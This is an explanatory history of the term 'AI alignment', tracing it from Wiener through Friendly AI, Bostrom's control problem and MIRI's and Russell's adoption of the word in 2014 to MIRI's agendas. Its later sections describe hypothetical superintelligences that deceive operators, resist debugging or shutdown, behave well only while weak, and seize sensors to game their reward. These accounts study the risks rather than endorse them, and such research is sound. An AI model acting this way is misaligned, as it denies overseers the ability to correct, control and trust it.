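# The origin and changing meaning of the term "AI alignment"

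## The problem and its earlier names

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people want or value. People use the phrase for research on future machines much smarter than their makers, and for the routine training that makes a chatbot helpful and inoffensive. In their survey *Large Language Model Alignment*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) define it as ensuring that AI systems "produce outputs that are in line with human values". They also concede that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

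The phrase "what people want" can mean several things, which is part of the problem. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Hu (2026) distinguishes what we intend, what we prefer and what would be in our best interest. A flattering chatbot, for example, may give users what they prefer without serving their interests. Hu adds moral rightness as a fourth standard because the other three consider only the user.

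### A common story about the word

There is a story about how one phrase came to cover so much. A clear telling of it comes from a commenter called hollerith, writing in May 2025 on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It makes three claims:

- The first people to speak of "alignment" in connection with AI mainly wanted to prevent human extinction, "or something similarly terrible", once machines had overtaken people in every relevant mental skill.
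- Later users loosened the word and gave it newer senses.
- Writers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, then began to call the original concept "superalignment", to keep it apart from those newer senses.

The comment puts the first use "10 to 13 years ago", which means 2012 to 2015.

In an exchange with hollerith, godelski remarked that most of Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about alignment, since they show three sensible-sounding laws going wrong. hollerith answered that Asimov never used the word. godelski replied that jargon changes while the concept stays the same, and that the coined phrase also covered much more than machines killing everyone.

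Both have a point, because one was dating the term and the other the concern behind it. That concern was in print by 1960 and was not confined to extinction. The term's history is more complicated than either of them allowed, since a version of it appeared in a 2002 paper about delegating tasks to software.

### Superintelligence, catastrophe and delegation

The extinction claim depends on the idea of superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from scientific discovery to good judgement and dealing with other people. Neither a chess program, however well it plays, nor a machine that matches a good scientist meets this definition. The definition does not specify how anyone would build a superintelligence.

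*The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) describes how building an AI of roughly human ability might lead fairly rapidly to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. The key step is that designing machines itself takes intelligence, so a machine that is good enough at it can design a better one, which can then do the same. If the process is fast, people get few chances to notice a mistake and correct it.

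An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second case includes a world where people survive but never again have a say in what happens. hollerith clearly meant to include this case, since the same comment thread contains a reference to an AI that kills us "or at least permanently disempowers us". The extinction claim is therefore fairly read as a claim about existential catastrophe in general.

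The principal-agent problem comes from economics and has nothing to do with catastrophe. *Principal-Agent Problems* (jimrandomh, 2020) defines it as a situation in which someone delegates a decision to an agent who has an incentive to choose differently from how the principal would want. For example, a homeowner who hires an estate agent on commission would like to wait a month for a better price, but the agent would get only a small share of the difference and would rather close the sale today.

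Somebody has to specify what a machine should pursue, and that specification plays the same role as an estate agent's commission. Dylan Hadfield-Menell makes this link explicit in his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that using incomplete or incorrect incentives to specify what an autonomous system should do creates a value alignment problem between the system and the people it acts for. The problem has the same structure whether the system sorts email or is a superintelligence, so people with very different worries could all find the vocabulary useful.

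### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that recorded past games, worked out which weighting of its factors went with winning, and used the new weights as it continued to play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

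Wiener thought people might well work out what such a machine was doing "sooner or later", but that this might be too late to be of use. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no signals about their position, so the patient falls over. Similarly, an off switch does not help an owner who cannot tell when to press it.

He gives three examples. In the first, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The second is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In the third, a government trains a machine on war games so that it can direct a nuclear war. If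 the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener concluded that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot interrupt in time, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A wrong purpose does its damage when nobody can step in, so people can protect themselves either by giving the machine the right purpose or by keeping the power to interfere. Wiener was pessimistic about keeping that power over very capable machines. He compared them to a clever Greek slave in a dull Roman household, and thought that a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

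Wiener did not name the problem, and the labels came decades later. *AI*, a set of slides by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, puts a slightly reworded version of Wiener's sentence next to King Midas, under the heading "Value misalignment". Shen and colleagues likewise begin their account of the origins of AI alignment with the 1960 article. Tracing the ideas to Wiener is reasonable, but it is not evidence about the history of the word. The ideas also fit the common story badly, because Wiener treated the bottle factory and the lost war as instances of one problem.

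### Friendly AI

By May 2001 the problem had a name, "Friendly AI", and in June Eliezer Yudkowsky published a nearly book-length account of it, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small US non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far more advanced than that.

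The definition concerns behaviour. Yudkowsky wrote that the term implied no particular internal solution, such as copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine. However, he ruled out solutions that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or believing false information, because these might work very well for a while and would then fail utterly. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. A machine that behaved well only because it was constrained would therefore meet the wording of the definition, but Yudkowsky rejected that approach.

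Yudkowsky had extinction in view, and wrote that what was at stake was "simply, the future of humanity", but his goal went well beyond survival. One of his quick summaries of Friendly behaviour included the end of involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, and he thought success could do as much good as failure could do harm. He also gave mundane examples. For a perfectly Friendly AI in charge of a city's traffic, being Friendly would come down to minimizing accidents. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article that had appeared in May, is similarly broad, and describes a Friendly AI as one that takes actions that are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

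Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described what a Friendly AI should aim at. He thought the hardest part was designing a goal that stays fixed while the machine rewrites itself and that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species", rather than choosing something nice for the AI to do. For example, an AI that learns to make humans smile may end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one built around a reward button may fill it with ever larger numbers that stand for reward. Extinction is explicitly the central danger in the paper, which appeared ten years before anyone at the institute called the problem alignment.

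The proposal starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what a person wants in the sense that Fred wants box B, even though he asked for box A. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would want if he knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of others. The AI would do this for humankind as a whole and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

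Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures of when extrapolation becomes unreliable. "Spread" is the degree to which a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would resent getting a banana and also resent not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Agreement between people depends on the strength and clarity of their preferences as well as on numbers, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one in 60%. The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. If the wishes proved too chaotic, a young Friendly AI would leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

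The obvious objection is that people want opposing things. A commenter called hamburga raised this with hollerith in the 2025 thread, adding that he did not know what his own desires were and that nobody can measure a desire. In reply, hollerith said that the AI's job would be to find out what people want, and that some futures would plainly revolt a person, however we describe that reaction. This answers the point about vagueness but does less to answer the point about conflict, for which the 2004 essay offers only a criterion for when to hold back. hollerith also conceded that Yudkowsky no longer has any hope for the plan.

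### "Value alignment" in 2002

Between those two texts, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) used "value alignment" in a title, though their concerns were very different. *User-agent value alignment* applies the principal-agent problem to a user, who is the principal, and a piece of technology, which is the agent. The two have different "value structures", and the user wants the agent to serve the user's aims.

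Shapiro and Shachter added a complication that human employers seldom face to the same degree. The artifact can sense and do only a few things, so it does not represent the task in the same terms as its user. For example, a driving program may register speed and distance, while its owner cares about arriving unruffled. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that must hold before the user can trust such an agent. They then gave a constructive proof that these conditions can always be created, meaning that the proof shows how to create them. Finally, they drew distinctions that let the user rank agents by how well they should be expected to behave.

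The setting was a symposium of the AAAI, the American association for AI research. Its *Safe Learning Agents* includes papers on safe adaptation in a car, "adjustable autonomy" and learning in mission-critical domains. Safety here had its ordinary engineering meaning, and the values in question were one user's.

Shapiro and Shachter wrote about the alignment of values between people and artificial agents ten years before the earliest date that hollerith gives, and their subject was not catastrophe. The common story about who used the word first is therefore wrong if it covers any use of "alignment" for the aims of an AI. A narrower claim about who later popularized the word could still be true, because those people may have arrived at "align" independently while thinking about how to match a machine's goals to a person's.

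### What people wrote from 2010 to 2013

Around 2012, people at and around the Singularity Institute used words other than "alignment" to name their subject in titles, abstracts and mission statements. If the common story has its dates right, the new term should have started to appear among people worried about superintelligence at about that time.

The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". In January 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a published conversation with the AI developer Ben Goertzel. The introduction to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes the institute as studying "AGI safety". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad, human-like abilities. A month later, in *Nine Ways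 to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote of "human-friendliness", followed by Yudkowsky's capitalised "Friendliness" in brackets, and doubted that anyone could guarantee it.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) preferred the language of control and contrasted a "controlled" intelligence explosion with an "uncontrolled" one. Bostrom, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote a chapter with Yudkowsky titled *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter, then awaiting publication, spoke of ensuring that AIs more intelligent than humans use that intelligence "for good rather than ill". In January 2013, Wikipedia's article on the subject was titled *Friendly artificial intelligence*.

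"Friendly AI" and "AGI safety" are names that could serve as the title of an encyclopedia article or the subject an institute says it studies. "For good rather than ill" is only a description, which nobody would use as a heading. These announcements don't use "aligned with human values" as either a name or a description. Somebody in this circle may well have written the phrase in passing, since "align" is an ordinary verb for making aims agree, but one such sentence would not mean that the term had been adopted.

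The later end of the range in the Hacker News comment fits the documents better than the earlier end. The earliest use of the word that Shen and colleagues quote is Russell's, from 2014, the year in which a few researchers adopted it as a name. Shen and colleagues also write that discussions and articles on AI alignment began to surface in 2012, and that the annual number of papers then rose from fewer than 20 to over 400 by 2017. This appears to support the earlier date, but they were sorting old papers under a present-day heading.

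### The control problem

In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the problem a rival name, the control problem, which is how the makers of a superintelligence can keep it from harming their interests. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarizes the reasoning behind the worry. A machine with intelligence like ours would soon design smarter versions, and these would design still smarter ones, until the machines' abilities dwarfed ours as ours dwarf a mouse's. Nothing in that process gives us special reason to expect that the resulting machines would share our goals.

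Bostrom treated this as a principal-agent problem. An employer can usually learn something from an employee's record, but a superintelligence with bad motives would have a strong reason to behave well while it was still weak, so a clean record at that stage proves little.

He sorted the possible remedies into two branches. Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its makers might isolate it from the outside world, deliberately limit its speed or knowledge, or install tripwires that shut it down if they detect signs of trouble. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals so that it does not try to do what capability control would prevent. Its makers might specify the goals directly or give it a procedure for working out good ones, such as coherent extrapolated volition. The two branches correspond fairly closely to the two defences in Wiener's article, the power to interfere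 and the right purpose.

The control problem and Friendly AI overlap a great deal but differ in two ways. First, Bostrom's methods of control included confining a machine and deliberately limiting its abilities, though he regarded these as a temporary help at best, whereas Yudkowsky in 2001 had ruled out any solution that relied on the machine's limits. Second, Friendly AI is about benefit to humans in general, while the control problem as Bostrom posed it is about the interests of whoever builds the machine. He kept this focus on the builders when he used the newer term "alignment". The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes an interview in which he defines it as ensuring that AI systems are "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". The article then identifies those people as private companies.

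### Three test cases

Definitions of alignment tend to sound alike until someone applies them to a particular machine. Three imaginary machines are enough to distinguish most of the definitions, and the older names for the problem already imply different judgments of all three.

The *confined machine* is a hypothetical superintelligence with hostile goals, locked up so well that it does useful work and harms nobody. Whether any real lock could hold it is a separate question. Capability control alone solves Bostrom's control problem in this case. The machine only partly fits the idea of Friendly AI: its actions benefit humans and harm none, as the 2001 definition requires, but its good behaviour depends on a constraint that Yudkowsky told designers never to count on. It is misaligned under a definition based on a machine's goals, but perhaps not under one based only on results.

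The *obedient machine* is a superintelligence that sincerely does what its operator, the person or group it acts for, wants. This operator wants to rule the world. If the operator also built the machine, there is no control problem, because the machine does not threaten its maker's interests. There is no principal-agent problem either, since the agent does exactly what the principal would want. But the machine is a serious danger to everyone else, so it is not Friendly. Yudkowsky discussed a smaller case, in which Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred acts from a hatred that he would disown if he became the person he hopes to be, so the murder is not part of his volition. The same might be true of a would-be dictator's wish to rule. Even if it were not, the dictator would be only one person among all those whose wishes make up the extrapolated volition of humankind.

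The *polite chatbot* is helpful, refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and is too weak to threaten humanity. The control problem does not arise, because there is no superintelligence to control. Friendly AI applies only to systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. That excludes a chatbot that just answers questions, but arguably only just includes one that also books its user's trains and pays for them. The polite chatbot is aligned by Shen and colleagues' definition, because its outputs are in line with human values and the definition does not depend on how powerful the system is.

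## How "alignment" became the name, 2014 to 2020

Stuart Russell and MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, took up the word "alignment" within weeks of each other in late 2014. Russell wrote publicly of a "value alignment problem", and MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in the paper that set out its research plans. Dated documents establish most of this. It is harder to settle who thought of the word first, because the evidence is mostly people's recollections from years later, which conflict.

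### The autumn of 2014

In early 2014 Russell was worried about very capable machines but apparently did not use the word "alignment". On 28 February he discussed them with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) covers the difficulty of encoding what a machine should aim for under the heading "Defining value" and does not use the word "alignment". GiveWell wrote the notes, so they are weak evidence about Russell's own vocabulary, but if he already had a name for the problem, a summary of his main points would be a likely place to find it.

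MIRI changed its wording that autumn. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later reported that drafts of its research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. Phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" appeared before the switch, when "aligned" was one wording among several. Outsiders can't easily check the drafts, but Bensinger's exact dates suggest that he was looking at files rather than relying on memory.

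Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) is a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers reply to one another's essays. It is usually dated 14 November, but that is the date of the essay it replies to, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). The usual date would suggest that MIRI took the word from Russell, because MIRI's draft was using it within six days. *The Myth Of AI*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, argued that the mythology surrounding AI does harm and that the algorithms themselves are useful. Edge's editor, John Brockman, wrote in his introduction that he hoped to publish a conversation about it. Edge lists eighteen respondents, with Russell second to last.

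Russell's comment came at least several days later. He had evidently read other replies first, since he mentions points made by Rodney Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold and complains that many contributors were answering the weaker arguments about AI risk. On 18 November, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI answered several contributors by name in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The original post ended with the paragraph he most agreed with, by the writer Pamela McCorduck, and did not mention Russell. An undated update underneath says that Russell "has now added a nice reply".

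Russell's comment was up by 26 November, when LessWrong's 2014 index of posts lists Bensinger's repost of it on that forum, which Yudkowsky founded. A reader in a LessWrong open thread for 24 to 30 November also presented it as a new response to an article "from earlier this month". Another reader regretted that it had appeared so much later than the other replies, after the article's early traffic had gone. Assuming that Muehlhauser would have noticed the comment if it had been there when he wrote, it went up between 18 and 26 November.

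The correction matters because MIRI's drafts had changed by 20 November. The published comment could have caused the change only if Russell posted it between the 18th and the 20th and MIRI revised its draft almost immediately. That is possible, but more likely both had encountered the word before either used it in public.

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and the Internet Archive saved a copy on 3 January 2015. *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI's announcement of the paper, defines "aligned" as describing a system smarter than humans that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The original announcement uses "aligning" and "aligned" but not the noun "alignment", which appears only in a July 2016 update, in the title of another agenda.

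### Who proposed it

Bensinger has given at least two accounts of where the term came from. In the shorter one, Russell suggested it to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Bensinger wrote the longer one after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. In it, Russell and MIRI both wanted a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" because the subject was starting to become a real field. Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it.

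This would explain why the word appeared in two places almost at once. It is also plausible, since the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, and someone answering a commenter under Bensinger's 2014 post said that Russell had dealt with MIRI personally. But these connections don't show who used the word first.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that Bensinger himself told readers to take his longer version with a grain of salt. He had shown it to Soares, who said that "on a skim" it did not quite match his own recollections. Soares's memory is of some importance because he co-wrote the agenda in which MIRI introduced the term, but he did not say which part he remembered differently. Bensinger's comment covers MIRI's thinking from 2001 onwards and has only a few sentences on the conversation with Russell, so the doubt may have nothing to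 do with the coinage, though it does show that people at MIRI had no single agreed account.

The second is a report from a forum user who co-hosted an event with Russell and asked him the question. The user wrote that Russell said he did not coin the name of the problem. This is the closest thing to testimony from Russell himself, but it is second-hand, and the user gave neither the exact question nor the exact answer. If the question was about "AI alignment", Russell's denial would not contradict Bensinger's account, in which MIRI chose that shorter form.

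Yudkowsky, however, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" in *AI alignment* (2015), his page for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The page's surviving text dates from January 2017, a little over two years after the events, so it is older than the forum recollections. It is good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed at that time about the origin of the longer phrase. Another forum user recalled him asking on Facebook for a good word for the field before anyone called it alignment. A dated copy of that post would be better evidence than another recollection because it would show when he was still looking for a name.

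Most of these statements can be true together, because someone can propose a word without having invented it. Russell might have come across "value alignment" in Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper, or he might have used an ordinary English verb. Based on the documents, he is the first person known to have used "value alignment problem" in print as a name for this problem. He probably suggested the word to MIRI, but that claim is based on memory.

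### Why they wanted a new word

According to Bensinger, both Russell and MIRI disliked Bostrom's term "control problem". Yudkowsky explained that the phrase can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and somebody had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing the rocket properly in the first place.

Yudkowsky had a different complaint about "AI safety". He thought that making an advanced AI produce good results was part of building it, and that a separate name would encourage people to treat it as an extra. He compared this to bridge building, where engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for stopping bridges from falling down. Russell had argued similarly in his Edge comment, comparing the problem to containment in nuclear fusion research.

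These reasons for preferring the word are clear, but they come from the January 2017 text and may not be the ones that mattered in 2014.

MIRI then had to decide whether to keep "value". Bensinger says it preferred "AI alignment" because people might otherwise equate value learning (getting a machine to work out what humans value) with the whole subject. The worry is understandable, since only one of the six supporting papers listed in MIRI's agenda was about value learning. The others covered corrigibility (getting a machine to cooperate when people correct it), decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, reliable reasoning in machines that modify themselves, and realistic models of the world. A machine could learn human values perfectly and still reason badly about a successor it was designing.

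Bensinger had two further objections to "value alignment". The term can suggest that people and machines each have values that need to be brought together, but in everyday speech "values" mostly belong to humans. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" specifically for humanity's true preferences, which made the word awkward as a neutral label for a machine's goals.

MIRI did not consistently follow the preference for leaving out "value" that Bensinger remembered. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky called the most important issue the "value loading problem", which was Bostrom's phrase. MIRI's second agenda, announced in July 2016, was titled "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

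A reader of Bensinger's 2014 post thought the phrase would also appeal to business. His example was a company whose stock-trading programs rewrite themselves. The company would want proof that a program altered beyond recognition still had the goal of making the company a profit, and it might fund research on "goal alignment" that it would ignore if the subject were the fate of humanity. He called this "just a branding suggestion", but it shows that someone in MIRI's audience saw from the start how easily the new word could be used without any concern about extinction.

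### How it spread

The fullest short chronology is davidad's reply to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* on LessWrong. In his account, Bensinger took the term from Russell's essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. The first step needs correcting, because MIRI had probably changed the term in its drafts before the essay appeared, and it had released its agenda by the end of 2014.

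The 2015 date is uncertain. Yudkowsky created his Arbital page on 26 March 2015, but the surviving wording is from January 2017, and the Internet Archive first saved the page in late 2017. The page may therefore not have called the field "AI alignment" from the beginning. A talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016 is firmer evidence. He described a robot whose utility function, the score it uses to rank outcomes, is misaligned with ours. He said that once people ask how to fix that without it breaking again later, "we are doing AI alignment theory".

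Christiano, who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was an important convert to the term because he already used a different one. In 2016 he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing, and his blog was called AI Control. davidad says the blog was renamed AI Alignment between 2016 and 2018. Another participant in a later argument about the word pointed out that ai-alignment.com was not registered until 2017, so the blog cannot have moved there earlier. Christiano at first thought he had used the term before the Arbital page, then accepted that he had misread the date.

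Christiano also recalled that Bensinger had suggested the word in an email thread as a replacement for "AI control", and had explained it as the principal-agent problem between developers and the AI they build. This links MIRI directly to Christiano, one of the people who did most to spread the term, though he would give it a narrower meaning than Yudkowsky's.

After that, the word began to appear in the names of things, and davidad thinks this is when it really took off:

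- In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized new research.
- In July 2018 the Alignment Forum opened as a place for researchers to post and discuss work.
- In April 2020 Wikipedia editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment".
- In October 2020 Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers.

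All four are public launches or edits that anyone can look up, so these dates are more reliable than davidad's opening claims about who took the word from whom. The Wikipedia change differs from the other three. "Motivation control" is close to Bostrom's "motivation selection", the part of his control problem that concerns a machine's goals, so the editors were using "alignment" for one part of the subject, while Yudkowsky had wanted it to cover the whole.

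Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* says that a yearly series of "AI alignment" literature reviews began in 2016. This is misleading as evidence that the term spread earlier, because the phrase is the timeline's description and doesn't establish what the first review was called. "AI safety" remained in use, as the timeline's title shows. In the discussion where davidad gave his chronology, someone who taught undergraduates at Smith College preferred "AI safety" because it was much clearer to newcomers.

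### Did it all come from MIRI?

From this history, davidad concluded that "pretty much every contemporary use" of "AI alignment" derives at least partly from MIRI's use. He included the alignment teams at OpenAI, papers from DeepMind, a group at Berkeley and scattered researchers in Europe. He considered the other possible sources weak candidates because Shapiro and Shachter's paper had only 18 citations and Russell had kept changing his terms, from "value alignment" to "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and finally "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

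Davidad's claim is persuasive for the exact phrase "AI alignment". MIRI had reasons to drop "value", Yudkowsky used the shorter form in 2016, and Christiano recalls getting it from Bensinger. Christiano's recollection is better evidence than anything davidad cited, because it traces the term from one named person to another. The Alignment Forum also grew out of LessWrong, which had been Yudkowsky's forum.

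People could also learn the phrase "value alignment" without having heard of MIRI. On 8 December 2014, two weeks before MIRI released its agenda, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported Russell's call for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Russell was an external adviser to the centre, and CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) does not mention MIRI. In Oxford, Bostrom's institute, FHI, quoted the passage containing "value alignment problem" as a description of its own position. Russell used "value alignment" again in a 2015 essay for Edge, and later told a general audience in a TED talk that it was the modern name for the King Midas problem.

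Davidad's claim is hardest to defend for Berkeley, where Russell taught and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. The researchers around him could have got the word directly from him rather than from MIRI. If Bensinger remembers correctly, MIRI also got it from Russell, so some of what davidad traced to MIRI would go back to Berkeley. Davidad's qualification "at least in part" keeps the claim from being false but makes it difficult to test, since few people working on the subject after 2018 could have avoided MIRI's influence altogether.

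MIRI's large role partly supports the common story, because the people there did mean to prevent a catastrophe. Russell shared that concern, but in the comment that put "value alignment problem" into print, he also said the problem would have to be solved "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems". The broader use of the word therefore dates from November 2014 and did not begin with chatbots.

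## Alignment as good outcomes from machines smarter than people

MIRI's first published definition of "aligned" appeared in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which used the word for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition excludes a machine that has good goals but pursues them badly, as well as one that skillfully pursues a harmful goal.

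Yudkowsky later defined the whole field more broadly, so that researchers have solved the problem only if running machines smarter than people has good results in the world. This is the purest form of outcome alignment. The 2014 definition comes close, because a machine that reliably pursues beneficial goals should usually bring about good results.

Soares and Fallenstein did not expect a machine to behave well just because it was intelligent. More resources help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with almost any goal has a reason to take resources that people are using. It also has a reason to deceive its operators and resist debugging, because the changes might stop it from pursuing its current goal. It would have these reasons even without a desire for power or any other human motive.

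### The three challenges of the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

Most of the agenda is about reliability. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant. A smarter machine could find much stranger shortcuts, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour outside them.

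Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted theory to come before practice, and used computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the opponent's next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No real program searches the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal know what their shortcuts should approximate. Nobody had a comparable ideal for a machine that reasons about the real world.

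Even a simple goal is hard to specify. Suppose a machine has to maximize the amount of diamond in the world. If its makers score it on its sensor readings, it may do best by seizing control of the sensors. If they score it on the world itself, they have to identify diamonds in the machine's model of the world. They might define diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms, but the machine's model might use quantum physics and contain nothing that obviously corresponds to the atoms in their definition.

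Another problem arises when a machine designs a smarter successor. The machine cannot check in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because it would already have to be as smart as the successor. It might instead reason that the successor thinks the same way it does, and that its own thinking is sound. But results in logic dating back to Kurt Gödel show that a machine relying on formal proof becomes inconsistent if it reasons this way.

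In this part of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein were looking for a design that is "alignable in the first place", whatever goal its makers then choose. It therefore does not matter here that filling the world with diamond is not a beneficial goal.

The second challenge is choosing the goal. In one example, a superintelligence given the goal of curing cancer steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people as test subjects. Its makers wanted a cure without anything bad happening, but what counts as "anything bad" depends on a great deal of shared human knowledge. Even a machine that understood what its makers meant might not act on it, just as people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives.

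Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine would have to learn values from examples, but it could learn the wrong ones. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may favour anything human-shaped that looks happy, and the machine may start building cheerful animatronic dolls. The machine needs to notice when its examples leave a question open and ask its operators.

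The third challenge arises because the first version of any such machine will contain mistakes. The shutdown problem is a small version of this challenge. It involves designing preferences that lead an agent to switch itself off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, while one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it. Soares and Fallenstein had only a partial solution. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because a clever agent could mislead people while staying within the technical definition of honesty.

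### Good outcomes by any route

Yudkowsky defined AI alignment on his Arbital page as the study of how to build advanced AI systems "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "good" and "advanced" as placeholders for complicated ideas that people were still debating. Researchers with different moral views could therefore work on the same problem, though they could not tell from the definition when they had solved it.

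The emphasis on results fits his comparisons with pointing a rocket and building a bridge, because he did not treat good outcomes as something to add after the AI is built.

This definition is much broader than the 2014 one, which describes a property of a machine. Yudkowsky included the whole research field, even the debate over how quickly an AI might gain capability once it passes certain thresholds. Russell's "value alignment problem" was to match an AI's preferences to human ones, and Yudkowsky called this the "primary subproblem". He listed value alignment as a design principle alongside corrigibility, transparency and "mild optimization", which means pursuing a goal without trying too hard.

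Christiano later cited the 2014 sentence about beneficial goals as evidence that people at MIRI often used "aligned" in a narrower sense than Yudkowsky's. This is a fair reading, because the sentence is about what the machine pursues and only the word "reliably" concerns results.

### From beneficial goals to the operators' interests

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a research programme called "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems". When MIRI announced the finished agenda on 27 July in *New paper* (2016), it had dropped the word "value" from the title. This change fits the preference for "AI alignment" that Bensinger remembered.

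The description of an aligned machine also changed, from one that pursued beneficial goals in 2014 to one that served its operators by 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked which design principles would best ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". Bensinger later cited this wording as a sign that MIRI's use of the word had changed.

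Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that an agent must learn the preferences of "its operators", and added in a footnote that this might instead mean all humans or all sapient creatures. They largely left that choice to philosophy, though they warned that total control over a superintelligence would give a few people unprecedented power. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a revised version of the agenda, they suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" would be more careful wording, because they did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines. In 2016 MIRI moved the operators from the discussion of method into the question that organized the whole agenda.

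The research problems changed more. In 2014 the cancer example led to the question of how a machine could learn what people value, but in 2016 much of the work was about getting a machine to do one job and leave everything else alone. Taylor and colleagues used a very similar example, in which a team wants a plan for curing Parkinson's disease. The team would welcome a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies, but not one that damages the biosphere with robotic laboratories. If researchers could state precisely what it means to find a cure "without doing anything drastic", many of the dangers in Bostrom's book might shrink.

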